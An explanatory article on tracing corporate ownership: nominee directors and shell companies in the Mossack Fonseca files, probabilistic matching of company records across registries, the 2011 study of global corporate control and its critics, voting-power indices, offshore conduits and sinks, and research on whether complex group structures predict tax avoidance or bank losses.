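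At least one of her companies was part of a corruption case. The Nicaraguan news outlet Confidencial reports that she chaired Nicstate Development, a company connected to former president Arnoldo Alemán, whom the next government accused of corruption. Searching for her name would have been a poor way to find the company, since an investigator would also have found almost 11,000 others.

The article's main case is a shipment of 35 tons of weapons, which Thai security forces found in December 2009 when they searched a cargo plane in Bangkok that had come from North Korea. The plane had been leased by SP Trading, a New Zealand company whose director was a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. SP Trading's sole owner was another company, whose director was a former housekeeper in Vanuatu who was also a director of scores of other companies. Both companies could be traced to GT Group, a company-formation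 business that had registered about 2,500 offshore companies. The cook pleaded guilty to making false statements on registration forms and received no penalty. Nobody has publicly identified the person who organized the shipment.

Holding many directorships can also be routine. A large corporate group may put the same in-house lawyer on the board of every subsidiary in a country, because each company needs a director and someone to sign its accounts. The difference is that the lawyer works for the owner and can explain what each company does. An outsider can sometimes check whether the companies appear in one group's consolidated accounts. If they do, the shared director probably reflects ordinary administration.

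Directorship dates also need checking. In 2011 an accountant in St Kitts who had been a nominee director of 30 Mossack Fonseca companies pleaded guilty to helping fraudsters launder money. The firm told its offices to replace him and backdate the change, in some cases by ten years. If a registry records when it received each document, an investigator can compare that date with the one on the document.

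### Companies formed on the same day

Shelf companies can be an innocent reason for a batch of new entities with the same registration date, similar names and the same first directors. A formation firm can save work by registering fifty at once and selling them over the next few years to fifty unrelated buyers. A single business may also need a batch, such as a leasing company that wants a separate company for each of the twenty aircraft it has just bought. The two cases can look alike in the registry at first, but later filings may distinguish them, because the shelf companies will acquire different owners and directors while the aircraft companies stay under the same owner.

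Fraudsters also order companies in sets. One of the men behind the South African investment fraud at Fidentia, which took money meant for some 46,000 widows and orphans, bought two sets of offshore companies from Mossack Fonseca in 2005 and 2006 for $59,000 in total. ICIJ does not give the companies' formation dates, so the case does not prove that a search for companies formed on the same day would have exposed the fraud.

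Transactions between companies are stronger evidence of a common purpose than a shared formation date. In February 2011 a British Virgin Islands company lent $200 million to a company in Cyprus. The next day the lender sold the right to collect the loan to a third company for $1, which sold it to a fourth for another $1. ICIJ traced these companies to people close to Vladimir Putin. The transfers were in Mossack Fonseca's files, and a company registry would not normally record them.

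### From a trace to an owner

A shared address or director usually leads investigators first to the firm that formed the companies, which authorities can order to name the owner. The accuracy of the answer depends on the firm's records and honesty. In 2011 the British Virgin Islands' Financial Investigation Agency asked Mossack Fonseca about the company Fincom Trade. The firm replied that the beneficial owner was the same former housekeeper who had served as a nominee director in the arms case.

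Inspecting a formation firm can be more effective than asking about its companies one at a time. After the leak, the Seychelles regulator asked who owned some of the firm's active companies, and employees admitted to one another that they might not be able to answer. The country's financial crime agency later audited the local office and found it had broken six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations. Company registries can also remove misused registered office addresses, as Companies House did in Britain.

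None of these sources shows what share of the companies flagged by an address, a director or a date turned out to be improper. In the files, ICIJ found at least 33 people and companies that the US government had blacklisted, but that figure covers only wrongdoing that one government had already identified. By the end of 2016, ICIJ had also counted 150 inquiries in 79 countries into the firm and the people who had dealt with it. Governments began some of these and companies began others. An inquiry can cover many companies or end without finding anything, so this number does not give a rate either. Findley and colleagues write that a large majority of shell companies serve legal purposes and a significant minority are central to crime, but they give no figure for either group.

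## Matching company records across registries

A registry number identifies a company only within its own registry. A Dutch company can have one number in the Netherlands, a different code in the LEI database, and only a name in its American parent's annual report. Record linkage, also called entity resolution, means deciding which records in different databases describe the same entity. Both errors and improvements in linkage change the apparent size of a corporate group, even in a year when the group forms no companies.

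Hazel Inc., an invented US group, names five subsidiaries in its Exhibit 21, including Hazel Europe B.V. Hazel Europe names four subsidiaries of its own in accounts filed with the Dutch registry. Hazel Inc. left these four off Exhibit 21 because they were small enough to omit. The group therefore has ten companies, counting the parent. An analyst trying to reconstruct the group has Exhibit 21, the LEI file and several countries' registries, but no identification number appears in all of them.

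### Cleaning names and choosing pairs

The analyst first puts every record into the same form. A program gives addresses a standard layout, converts names to lower case and removes punctuation, so that "Hazel Europe B.V." and "HAZEL EUROPE BV" become the same text. Moving the legal form into a separate field is safer than deleting it, because Hazel Trading Ltd and Hazel Trading GmbH are two companies. Even identical names can belong to different entities. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) studied links between suppliers to the US government and their ultimate parents, and found that the two companies had the same name after cleaning in 55 percent of them.

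Matching the UK register's 5.5 million companies against the LEI database's 3.4 million records would produce more than 18 trillion pairs, which is too many to compare. Programs therefore use blocking, comparing only records that share some feature, such as a word in the name or a postcode. If two records of the same company share none of the chosen features, the program never compares them, and no later step can recover the match.

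The program then compares the remaining pairs field by field. Registration numbers either match or don't. For names, the program can use a measure that allows for misspellings, such as edit distance, the number of letters that must change to turn one name into the other. Abbreviations are harder to match. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025), which compares distance measures with language models on variations of Portuguese company names, reports that the models still struggled with abbreviations and differences in wording.

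### Scoring a pair

The standard way to combine these comparisons into one score dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter formalised earlier work by Newcombe and others, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts. For each field, their model uses two probabilities:

- **m** is the probability that the field agrees when the two records describe the same entity. It falls short of 1 because of typing errors, house moves and changes of name.
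- **u** is the probability that the field agrees when the records describe different entities. It measures coincidence.

A field that agrees has a weight of log2(m/u), and one that disagrees has a weight of log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The model also needs prior odds, the odds of a match before anyone looks at the fields. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from the free matching program Splink, shows that one can add the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds or multiply the prior odds by each m/u.

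Suppose the analyst has an LEI record and is looking for the same company in a registry of about a million. The prior odds for any one registry record are then about one in a million. The names are similar, with m = 0.9 and u = 0.001, and the addresses agree, with m = 0.8. The value of u for the address depends on what kind of address it is. These numbers are illustrative, and the weights are in brackets:

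| | Ordinary address (u = 0.00001) | Mass-registration address (u = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,000,000 (−19.9) | 1 to 1,000,000 (−19.9) |
| Name agrees | × 900 (+9.8) | × 900 (+9.8) |
| Address agrees | × 80,000 (+16.3) | × 8 (+3.0) |
| Final odds of a match | 72 to 1 (+6.2) | 1 to 139 (−7.1) |

Counting companies gives the same answer. Among a million unrelated companies, about 1,000 would have a similar name by chance. If a tenth of all companies use the mass-registration address, about 100 of those 1,000 would also share that address. The right company has a 0.72 chance of agreeing on both fields (0.9 × 0.8), so the odds that a company matching on both is the right one are 0.72 to 100, or about 1 to 139. At the ordinary address, the expected number of unrelated companies matching on both fields is 0.01.

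A program that used one average u for all addresses would score both cases the same. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* describes how to fix this by adjusting u for how common each value is. The adjustment matters a lot for companies because formation agents give thousands of unrelated clients the same address.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another, both among true matches and among non-matches. This is often untrue of company data. If the analyst treated street, postcode and city as three separate fields, each with a ratio of 8, a shared mass-registration address would count three times, raising the odds from 1:139 to about 1:2 with no new evidence. The same problem arises when a formation agent registers a batch of similarly named companies at its own office, because the names and addresses agree for one shared reason.

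The last step in scoring is to choose thresholds. In the original model, described in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), the thresholds classify each pair as a match, a non-match or indeterminate, and they depend on how many false and missed matches the user will accept. A person usually reviews the indeterminate pairs.

### One wrong link

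A program groups records by following the matches. If record A matches B and B matches C, the program treats all three as one company, even if A and C look different. It then adds the ownership links from the annual report, the LEI file and any accounts.

If the program fails to match Hazel Europe in Exhibit 21 to Hazel Europe in the Dutch registry, it cannot link the four companies in the Dutch accounts to the American parent. The group then appears to have six companies instead of ten.

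A false match can do more damage. Suppose Hazel Inc. owns Hazel Finance Ltd in England, and an unrelated group of 300 companies owns a different Hazel Finance Ltd in Ireland. If a program treats the two as one company, it joins the groups, and the analyst sees a single group of about 310.

Comparing more pairs of companies can therefore make the final map of corporate families worse. Gupta tried to rebuild 181 families, first by comparing only suppliers that shared a distinctive word in their names, then by comparing every possible pair. When Gupta's program compared every pair, its score for individual links rose from 32.2 to 39.4 out of 100, but the share of families it rebuilt exactly fell from 16.6 to 14.9 percent. With so few families, the fall could be due to chance, but the result does show that better scores on pairs need not produce better groups.

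Some false links are already in the official data. The US award records list an Australian subsidiary as Raytheon's ultimate parent, and a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Gupta tried to catch such errors with a rule that flagged corporate families whose members' names did not resemble the parent's. Applied strictly, the rule would also have removed Berkshire Hathaway, a real conglomerate whose businesses have unrelated names, so the large families had to be checked by hand.

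### Databases, formats and tools

Some of this work has already been done in shared databases such as OpenCorporates, which since 2010 has combined records from what are now more than 140 government registries and other official sources into one searchable set. Its coverage of ownership is much less even than its coverage of companies. In June 2026, 99.8 percent of its statements about who controls a company came from the UK, and almost half of its parent–subsidiary links, counted before duplicates were removed, concerned Delaware. OpenCorporates takes those links from SEC filings, so a subsidiary that a US group leaves out of Exhibit 21 will usually be missing from them too.

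The Beneficial Ownership Data Standard is a common format for ownership data, with separate records for entities, people and the relationships between them. Open Ownership develops the standard and has republished GLEIF's data in it, as it announced in *Global legal entity ownership data available in line with latest version*. With a common format, analysts don't have to work out that one country's "shareholder" column corresponds to another's "member" column, but they still have to establish whether two records describe the same company.

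An analyst can use a shared identifier to match company records across registries without comparing names. GLEIF and OpenCorporates publish files that pair Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) with OpenCorporates IDs, described in GLEIF's *Download OpenCorporates ID-to-LEI Relationship Files*, which link an LEI record to a registry record. This helps only with companies that have an LEI, which most small subsidiaries do not need.

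For the rest, the analyst can use a program such as Splink, developed by Britain's Ministry of Justice. According to Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*, it can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute and estimates its model without manually matched examples. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has used it to estimate which companies belong to the same ownership group. Many subsidiary lists contain only company names, and Splink's developers warn that it is not designed for such tables.

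### Recent accuracy on company data

Language models are now very good at deciding whether two records describe the same entity. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, tested several on records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists, company registries and other public sources. OpenSanctions' older rule-based program had an F1 score of 91.3 percent, and the best language model, GPT-4o, had 99.0 percent. F1 combines precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found). In every 10,000 pairs, the rules produced about 1,410 false matches and GPT-4o about 90. The language models mostly erred by failing to match names across alphabets or by rejecting true matches over small discrepancies, such as a date one day out.

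These scores make every method look better than it is. About 77 percent of the pairs were true matches, so a program that labelled every pair a match would score 87.0 percent. A third of the pairs were matches that followed automatically from other matches. Only 23 percent of the pairs involved companies or other organisations, and about half of those were matches, so the overall score is a poor guide to accuracy on companies alone. Blocking had also already selected pairs with something in common. Smith and colleagues expect further gains to come mainly from blocking, grouping and human review.

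Finding the members of a corporate group is a different task, since a parent and its subsidiary are supposed to be different entities. HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, but nothing in the two names would tell a program so. Gupta divided 13,716 supplier–parent links by how much the names had in common:

| | Identical names | A distinctive word in common | No distinctive word in common |
|---|---|---|---|
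| Share of all links | 55.0% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Links that survived blocking, all seven methods combined | 100% | 91.0% | 6.8% |
| Links found by the best text-comparison method | 100% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Links found by a small language model | 100% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

The last two rows assume that the program receives the pair, but in practice blocking would have discarded 93.2 percent of the links between companies with unrelated names. Addresses hardly help, because about 94 percent of the parents never appeared as suppliers and so had no address in the data. Among true pairs where both companies had an address, at most a tenth in any column shared one.

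Gupta checked 794 of the links between such different names against the parents' Exhibit 21 lists and found 64.2 percent of the subsidiaries there. When the lists came from randomly chosen other parents, the rate was 0.16 percent, so most of the links are real. The labels are still imperfect. For 248 entities, two official sources based on the same registrations both listed a separate parent, and in 18.5 percent of these cases the parents were substantively different.

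The low scores apply to programs given only names and addresses. The language model in the table converts each name into numbers and measures how close two names' numbers are. Gupta did not test whether a larger model might have learned in training that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace. Gupta argues that progress will come from looking up ownership filings before choosing which pairs to compare.

### Extracting subsidiaries from annual reports

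In a GLEIF pilot that Manolova described in November 2025, language models read annual reports and listed the subsidiaries. By June 2026, GLEIF was using the method to confirm parent links in the LEI database and to prompt corrections.

A model reads the report and proposes a list of subsidiaries, then checks the list for omissions and wrong entries. It produces a final version with page references and standardised country names. Staff can compare this version with a list made by hand. GLEIF also used existing LEI records to improve the instructions it gives the models. Manolova reports that a smaller, cheaper model with improved instructions did better than a larger one.

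The pilot found about as many entities as manual review and often identified subsidiaries that people had missed. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because two lists of 200 names can still differ by 40 names. Manolova gives no error rate and recommends combining both methods.

GLEIF has also worked with Open Ownership and OpenSanctions on a demonstration that adds extracted links to ownership and sanctions data. GLEIF's *The Transparency Fabric 2.0* uses Bank Saderat PLC as its example, partly because British companies' annual reports are free to download, and warns that the results may include AI hallucinations. Even an error-free model can extract only what a company discloses, and Alphabet's latest Exhibit 21 lists three subsidiaries.

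### When better matching looks like growth

Suppose the analyst misses the Hazel Europe match in 2025 and finds it in 2026 with a better program. Hazel would then appear to grow from six companies to ten, even though it formed and bought none that year.

GLEIF's extraction could make many corporate groups appear to expand at once. It can prompt updates outside the annual renewal, so dozens of a group's long-standing subsidiaries might gain a parent link in the same month. Anyone who dated the subsidiaries by when the links appeared would mistake them for a burst of new entities.

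Duplicates also distort the count. The OpenCorporates figures for June 2026 include 4.64 million subsidiary links before duplicates are removed and 3.46 million after. An analyst who used the cleaned count one year and the raw count the next would report 34 percent growth even if the number of links had not changed.

Formation dates help expose false growth, but they miss growth by acquisition. If Hazel buys a twenty-year-old company, that company is new to the group despite its old formation date. A better check is to keep each year's files and run the same program on all of them. If the 2026 program also finds ten Hazel companies in the 2025 files, the apparent growth came from a change in the matching. This check fails when the documents have changed, as they did when many British groups published their first full subsidiary lists in 2011.

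## The 43,060-company study and measures of corporate control

An analyst who has matched company records and mapped the ownership links between them can use the percentage held in each link to estimate who controls each company. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) estimated control of 43,060 multinationals and found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of it. Newspapers reported that 147 companies ran the world. Whether the study supports that claim depends on how the researchers calculated control from shareholdings and on whether a fund manager counts as the owner of its clients' shares.

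### Tracing a million ownership links

The data came from the 2007 edition of Orbis, a commercial database with about 37 million companies and people and 13 million ownership links. The researchers selected companies that held stakes of at least 10 percent in companies in more than one country. Many of the selected companies belonged to larger multinationals, so the researchers kept only the listed company at the top of each group. For example, they counted the Coca-Cola Company but not a bottling company that it part-owns. This left 43,060 multinationals in 116 countries.

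A program then traced every company in which each multinational held shares, directly or indirectly, and all its direct and indirect shareholders. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and people and 1,006,987 links. Many of the links are minority stakes, so the network is much wider than a set of corporate groups. About three-quarters of it formed a single connected piece, which contained 36 percent of the multinationals but 94 percent of their total revenue.

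### Turning shares into control

Suppose A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 60 percent of C. A's economic share of C is 60 percent of 60 percent, or 36 percent. If C pays out $100 and B passes on everything it receives, A gets $36. But A can outvote everyone else at B, and B can outvote everyone else at C, so A can control C completely.

Integrated ownership extends the economic calculation to a whole network. Let W be a matrix in which row i, column j gives the fraction of company j that i owns directly. Multiplying W by itself gives the shares that each owner holds through one intermediate company, and multiplying again gives those held through two. The total is:

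W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse gives the sum of the infinite series in one step. In the example, the only non-zero entry in W² is A's indirect stake of 0.36 in C. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) finds the owners of news websites in the same way, multiplying stakes along each chain and adding the results across chains. For cbsnews.com in July 2020, this calculation attributes 87.31 percent to Sumner Redstone and 12.55 percent to the investor Mario Gabelli.

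To measure control, Vitali and colleagues replaced W with a matrix of direct control, which they estimated in three ways:

- **Linear model:** control equals the share owned, so A has 36 percent of the control over C.
- **Threshold model:** an owner with more than half the shares has all the control, so A has 100 percent.
- **Relative model:** each owner's share is squared and divided by the sum of all the owners' squared shares. If one other investor holds the remaining 40 percent at both B and C, A has 48 percent of the control over C. If 40 investors hold 1 percent each, A has 98 percent.

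The main results use the threshold model. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of control measures, criticizes the model for giving no influence to anyone without a majority. This criticism can't be quite right, because fund managers with small stakes in many companies rank near the top. Vitali and colleagues apply the threshold model in a worked example and leave the stakes unchanged, which suggests that minority owners keep control in proportion to their shares when nobody has a majority.

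The study then weighted each shareholder's control over other companies by those companies' revenue, not counting the shareholder's own revenue. Walmart, one of the largest companies by revenue, scored zero because it held no shares in other multinationals.

### Why circular holdings need a correction

The formula exaggerates control when companies own one another. Suppose P and Q are each worth $100 million before counting their shareholdings, and each owns 80 percent of the other. P's total is its own $100 million plus 80 percent of Q's total, which already includes 80 percent of P's total. The formula gives each company $500 million, or $1 billion for the pair, although together they are worth only $200 million.

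The correction removes every link that points back to the company being measured. Without Q's stake in P, P's score is its own $100 million plus 80 percent of Q's $100 million, or $180 million.

Vitali and colleagues also found that the formula overstates the control of shareholders outside the loop. In their example of six firms worth 1 each, the formula gives an outside firm a total of 6, the value of the entire network, because it holds 10 percent of one firm in the loop. Their method reduces this to 1.5. The larger figure is reasonable as a measure of economic ownership, since all the profits of a loop must eventually go to the investors outside it, but not as a measure of control, because a shareholder with 10 percent of one firm cannot decide what six firms do.

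*Economic relativity* (2025), a paper on valuing groups with cross-holdings, argues that an analyst needs the inverse only when the values of the companies inside the group are unknown.

### The 737 shareholders and the core

The network had a small core of 1,318 companies, each of which owned shares in every other, directly or through intermediaries. About three-quarters of the ownership of core companies stayed within the core, and about three-quarters of its members were financial companies. The core included 295 of the multinationals, and 147 of these were among the 737 top shareholders. The results were similar under all three models:

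| Model of control | Shareholders with 80% of control | Core multinationals among them | Control held by those multinationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 763 | 151 | 39.5% |
| Threshold | 737 | 147 | 38.4% |
| Relative | 648 | 122 | 37.3% |

The 737 were 0.61 percent of the shareholders and multinationals in the ranking. Revenue was much less concentrated, with the top 4.35 percent accounting for 80 percent of the total. Vitali and colleagues called the top of the core an economic "super-entity", but acknowledged that no study had shown whether it had ever acted as a bloc.

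### Shares held for other people

Barclays came first in the ranking, with about 4 percent of all control. Most of the other top companies were banks, insurers and fund managers. Faust (2014), in *„Global Corporate Control“?*, considers this seriously misleading. Many banks own fund management companies, and the study apparently credited the bank with shares that the fund manager held for its clients. Under German rules, those shares belong to a separate pool that an independent custodian looks after. The bank earns fees on the pool but has no claim to the gains, and the clients keep their assets if the bank fails.

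Barclays sold its fund management business to BlackRock in 2009, and Faust expected BlackRock to lead the ranking if anyone repeated the study. Barclays had therefore owed its position mainly to that business rather than to its own investments. Faust also suspected double counting, because State Street, in fifth place, is a major custodian of other funds' shares.

Even a fund manager with voting rights may do little with them. An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, so it cannot threaten to sell, and it competes on low fees, which discourages spending on company oversight. Faust reports that BlackRock voted at about 15,000 shareholder meetings a year with 20 people assigned to the work, or about 750 each. Research by Faust's team found no sign that all the funds within one bank or insurer acted together, let alone those of 147 competing companies. Shareholder influence also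 depends on national law. In Germany, shareholders exercise much of their influence through a supervisory board that may include employee representatives.

Vitali and colleagues partly anticipated these objections. They defined control as the potential to influence companies, whether or not the shareholder uses it, and noted that a fund can press managers privately without voting. The voting evidence they cite is mixed. One Fidelity fund opposed management on governance proposals 33 percent of the time, compared with an average of more than 60 percent in 11 other cases.

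A fund manager holding shares for clients also differs from a nominee. The Conversation's *Who owns the world* points out that a nominee normally follows the beneficial owner's instructions, whereas a fund manager decides how to invest other people's money. A later study by members of the same team, *The architecture of power* (2019), mentions signs that even passive investors are becoming more active, such as BlackRock's pressure on ExxonMobil to assess its climate risks.

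These replies defend the claim that voting rights are concentrated, but among fund managers more than banks. They do not support the newspapers' claim that 147 companies exercise control together. The agreement among the three models does not answer Faust's objection either, because all three start from the same list of owners.

### Voting power

A voting-power index measures how often a shareholder's votes decide the outcome. *De Facto Control* (2017) works through a company whose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes. If a decision needs 51 percent, three combinations can win: the first two shareholders, the first and third, or all three. The largest shareholder is essential to all three combinations, and each of the others is essential to one. Dividing by the total of five gives each shareholder's power:

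| Votes needed | Holder of 50% | Holder of 49% | Holder of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 67% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With a 51 percent requirement, the smallest shareholder receives 1 percent of the dividends but has as much voting power as the holder of 49 percent. This method is the normalized Banzhaf index. The Shapley–Shubik index instead counts how often each shareholder completes a majority across all the orders in which the shareholders could join a coalition. For the same company, it gives about 67, 17 and 17 percent.

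These indices describe a single vote at a single company and are hard to extend to ownership loops. According to *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021), no such model has gained general acceptance in corporate finance. Abeltino and colleagues describe a newer hybrid, Network Power Flow, which Mizuno and colleagues introduced in 2023. A program puts each company's shareholders in random order and adds up their stakes until the total reaches a majority. It treats the shareholder whose stake completes the majority as the controller and traces control through the network. The program repeats this many times and averages the results to measure how much control passes through each owner, including companies in the middle of ownership chains.

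*Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) argues that this measure identifies important intermediaries better than PageRank, which was developed to rank web pages. PageRank can give a shareholder a high score because of its connections, even if the shareholder can never complete a majority.

### Conduits and sinks

Ownership chains can also show which countries corporate groups use for holding companies. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (Garcia-Bernardo, Fichtner and colleagues, 2017) used Orbis data from November 2015 on 98 million companies and 71 million ownership links to identify sinks and conduits. A sink is a jurisdiction where ownership chains tend to end, and a conduit is one they pass through on the way to or from a sink.

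The researchers followed each chain from a company up through its owners until the product of the stakes fell below 0.1 percent. They valued a chain by multiplying the first company's revenue by the stakes along the chain. For example, a company with $50 million in revenue, held through stakes of 80 and 50 percent, contributes $20 million. They counted consecutive companies in the same country as one step.

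A country's sink score is the value arriving minus the value leaving, as a share of all value in the network, divided by the country's share of world GDP. A country with 1 percent of world GDP that receives 15 percent of the network's value and passes on 3 percent scores 12. Countries scoring above 10 counted as sinks. A conduit had to score above 1 on two similar measures, one for value coming from sinks and one for value going to them.

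They identified 24 sinks, including the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda, Jersey, Luxembourg and Hong Kong. Five countries were large conduits but not sinks: the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland. Chains also passed through these five to countries that were not offshore centers, so a holding company in one of the five does not by itself indicate a route to a tax haven.

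The second-highest sink score, Taiwan's 2,278, looks like an error. Dividing a jurisdiction's net inflow by its score, using the figures in the study's supplement, gives a number proportional to its GDP. Taiwan's score seems to be based on a GDP about half that of the British Virgin Islands, although Taiwan's economy is larger than Hong Kong's. Even if its score were recalculated with Hong Kong's smaller GDP, Taiwan would score only about 4, too low to be a sink. The main routes through the five large conduits lead to other sinks, so the finding about those routes probably does not depend on Taiwan's score.

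The classification also depends on the thresholds. Raising the sink threshold to 100 reclassifies Luxembourg, Cyprus and Hong Kong as conduits, while the five large conduits stay the same. Raising the conduit threshold to 10 leaves only the Netherlands and Belgium as conduits. Belgium qualified mainly because of a stake in Shell that passed through Dutch and Belgian companies to a Luxembourg company belonging to the custodian Euroclear. The data did not identify the owners beyond that point.

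Missing records probably make offshore centers look less important than they are. Many Delaware companies were absent from the data, and secretive jurisdictions report their companies less consistently.

### Measuring the complexity of one group

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues describe HSBC as having at least 828 entities in 71 countries and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev as having at least 680 in 60. Such counts do not show how the companies are arranged. Two invented groups, Oak and Elm, have six entities each but very different structures:

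```
OAK

Oak plc (UK)
├── 100% Oak Retail Ltd (UK)
├── 100% Oak Property Ltd (UK)
├── 100% Oak Transport Ltd (UK)
├── 100% Oak Ireland Ltd (Ireland)
└── 100% Oak France SAS (France)

ELM

Elm plc (UK)
└── 100% Elm Holdings BV (Netherlands)
    └── 60% Elm Finance SARL (Luxembourg)
        │   other owners: Elm Patents 20%, unknown 20%
        └── 60% Elm Patents Ltd (Bermuda)
            │   other owner: unknown 40%
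            └── 100% Elm Trading Ltd (Hong Kong)
                └── 100% Elm Services Ltd (British Virgin Islands)
```

Five measures capture the differences. They leave out the shareholders of the two parent companies:

| Measure | Definition | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity count | Legal entities in the group, including the parent | 6 | 6 |
| Depth | Levels from the parent to the most distant company, counting the parent as the first | 2 | 6 |
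| Jurisdictions | Different places where the entities are registered | 3 | 6 |
| Cycles | Closed loops of ownership | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown-owner share | Ownership links that end at an unidentified owner, divided by all ownership links | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Elm plc controls every company below it because there is a majority stake at each step. Its economic share, measured by integrated ownership and including the loop between Elm Finance and Elm Patents, is only 68 percent of Elm Finance and 41 percent of each of the three companies below. Unidentified owners are entitled to the other 59 percent of those three but cannot outvote Elm at any of them.

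Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017), in *Global ownership and corporate control networks*, studied 53.5 million companies and found that parents' indirect control through other subsidiaries mattered for 54 percent of foreign subsidiaries but only 15 percent of domestic ones. Outsiders often cannot measure how deep these chains of control are, because even the OECD's platform seldom names a subsidiary's immediate parent.

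The measures can also change in unexpected ways. If Oak plc formed 50 more British subsidiaries directly below itself, its entity count would rise to 56, but nothing else in the table would change. If no public record mentioned Elm Services, Elm's entity count, depth and number of jurisdictions would each fall from six to five, so greater secrecy would make the group look simpler. These examples do not address whether a complex structure predicts wrongdoing.

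The unknown-owner share is the most direct of the five measures of opacity to outsiders, but it works only if the database records that an owner is missing. If an analyst left out the unidentified owners and scaled the known stakes up to 100 percent, Elm's score would fall from 25 percent to zero. Elm's board may know exactly who the missing owners are, since Elm Finance and Elm Patents would normally keep their own lists of shareholders.

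## Does a complex structure predict tax avoidance or misconduct?

The six levels and ownership loop that make Elm look more suspicious than Oak are a useful warning only if complex groups avoid more tax, lose more money or break the law more often than simple ones. Researchers have found some evidence of all three. The strongest evidence is about banks that expanded into new lines of business, which is not the same as forming more companies. There is very little evidence on whether a sudden rise in the number of entities predicts trouble.

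### What ordinary structures look like

Most US corporate structures are simple. In the tax returns that Agarwal and colleagues used, the median firm had three domestic subsidiaries and the average was eight. Public companies had a median of seven and private companies two. In at least three-quarters of the annual observations, the firm had only one layer of subsidiaries below the parent.

About a quarter of the observations included partnerships, which have more flexible and more complicated tax and accounting rules than corporations. A partnership can, for example, give one owner a larger share of its losses than of its profits. At least half of the observations with partnerships included a lopsided arrangement of this kind, so an analyst can infer little from finding one, even though it looks like tax planning and sometimes may be.

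Firm size matters much more than tax for the number of subsidiaries in these data. Other things being equal, a firm with twice the assets of another had about 24 percent more subsidiaries. When a single firm doubled in size, its subsidiary count rose by about 13 percent. In the same within-firm estimates, a rise in a firm's tax rate from zero to 35 percent would be associated with only about 1 percent fewer subsidiaries.

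### Subsidiary locations and tax rates

Research on tax avoidance mostly looks at the location of subsidiaries rather than their number. Dyreng and Lindsey (2009) linked subsidiaries in tax havens to lower tax rates, and Dyreng, Lindsey and Thornock (2013) studied Delaware as a haven inside the United States. Rozanski, Williams and Wilson (2026), in *Are Two Better than One?*, used subsidiary locations from the Exhibit 21 lists of profitable US firms for 1994 to 2023 to look for the countries associated with the lowest cash tax rates, rather than starting from a list of havens. A firm's cash tax rate is the tax it actually pays as a share of its pre-tax profit.

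Ireland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands came first. Australia and Japan came next, even though both have high official tax rates. A firm with a subsidiary in Japan probably has customers there, so its lower tax rate may have more to do with the kind of firm it is than with the subsidiary. Rozanski and colleagues also warn that the savings may not come from operations in those countries.

Rozanski and colleagues then tested 583 pairs of countries. The ten pairs most strongly linked to low tax had about three times the effect of the top ten single countries. This fits how some tax schemes work. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which they say Apple, Meta and Alphabet used, needed two Irish subsidiaries and one Dutch one. But the comparison may overstate the pairs' advantage. Even if no pair had a real link to tax, about 15 of the 583 would show a statistically significant negative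 link by chance, compared with about one of the 44 single countries.

The number of entities is a poor guide to tax avoidance, since the Irish scheme sheltered billions in profit with only three companies.

Firms are also more likely to omit subsidiaries in havens from Exhibit 21. If a low-tax firm stops naming its Bermuda company, it appears in the data as having no presence there, which makes Bermuda look less useful for reducing tax than it is. Rozanski and colleagues adjust for the general quality of each firm's disclosure, but this cannot restore a missing name. Such omissions might partly explain why they found Bermuda less effective than several non-haven countries.

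Researchers can study complexity more directly in Taiwan, because public companies there disclose their full structures. Hsu, Liu and Nathan (2019) found, according to Agarwal and colleagues, that investors had poorer information about the more complex Taiwanese groups, and that this opacity supported tax avoidance. The sample was small, about 180 firms a year.

### Complex banks and operational losses

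Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, mis-selling and botched transactions. In one case, a Citibank vice president created phony accounts and used them to obtain more than $10 million in loans.

Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021), in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, used a change in US law to test whether such losses increase when a bank becomes more complex. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 had largely kept commercial banks out of the securities business. The Federal Reserve later let some banks own securities subsidiaries, but limited revenue from otherwise forbidden securities to 10 percent of the subsidiaries' total revenue. It raised the limit to 25 percent in December 1996, and Congress abolished it in November 1999.

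In their 2016 draft, the researchers compared 1994–1996 with 2000–2002. They expected the largest expansion at banks that had already moved beyond ordinary banking before the rules changed, especially those with securities subsidiaries. The share of income from sources other than interest rose from 22 to 32 percent at banks with securities subsidiaries and from 12 to 15 percent at other banks. Operational losses also became more frequent and more costly at the banks the old rules had constrained, relative to other banks and to financial firms the rules had never covered.

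The published study found that losses rose in the banks' traditional business as well as in the new one. This suggests that expansion had stretched their managers, and Chernobai and colleagues attribute the losses to managerial failure. Of all this research, the finding comes closest to evidence of opacity to principals, since an overextended head office may lose track of what its subsidiaries are doing. But the researchers measured losses and did not examine what boards knew.

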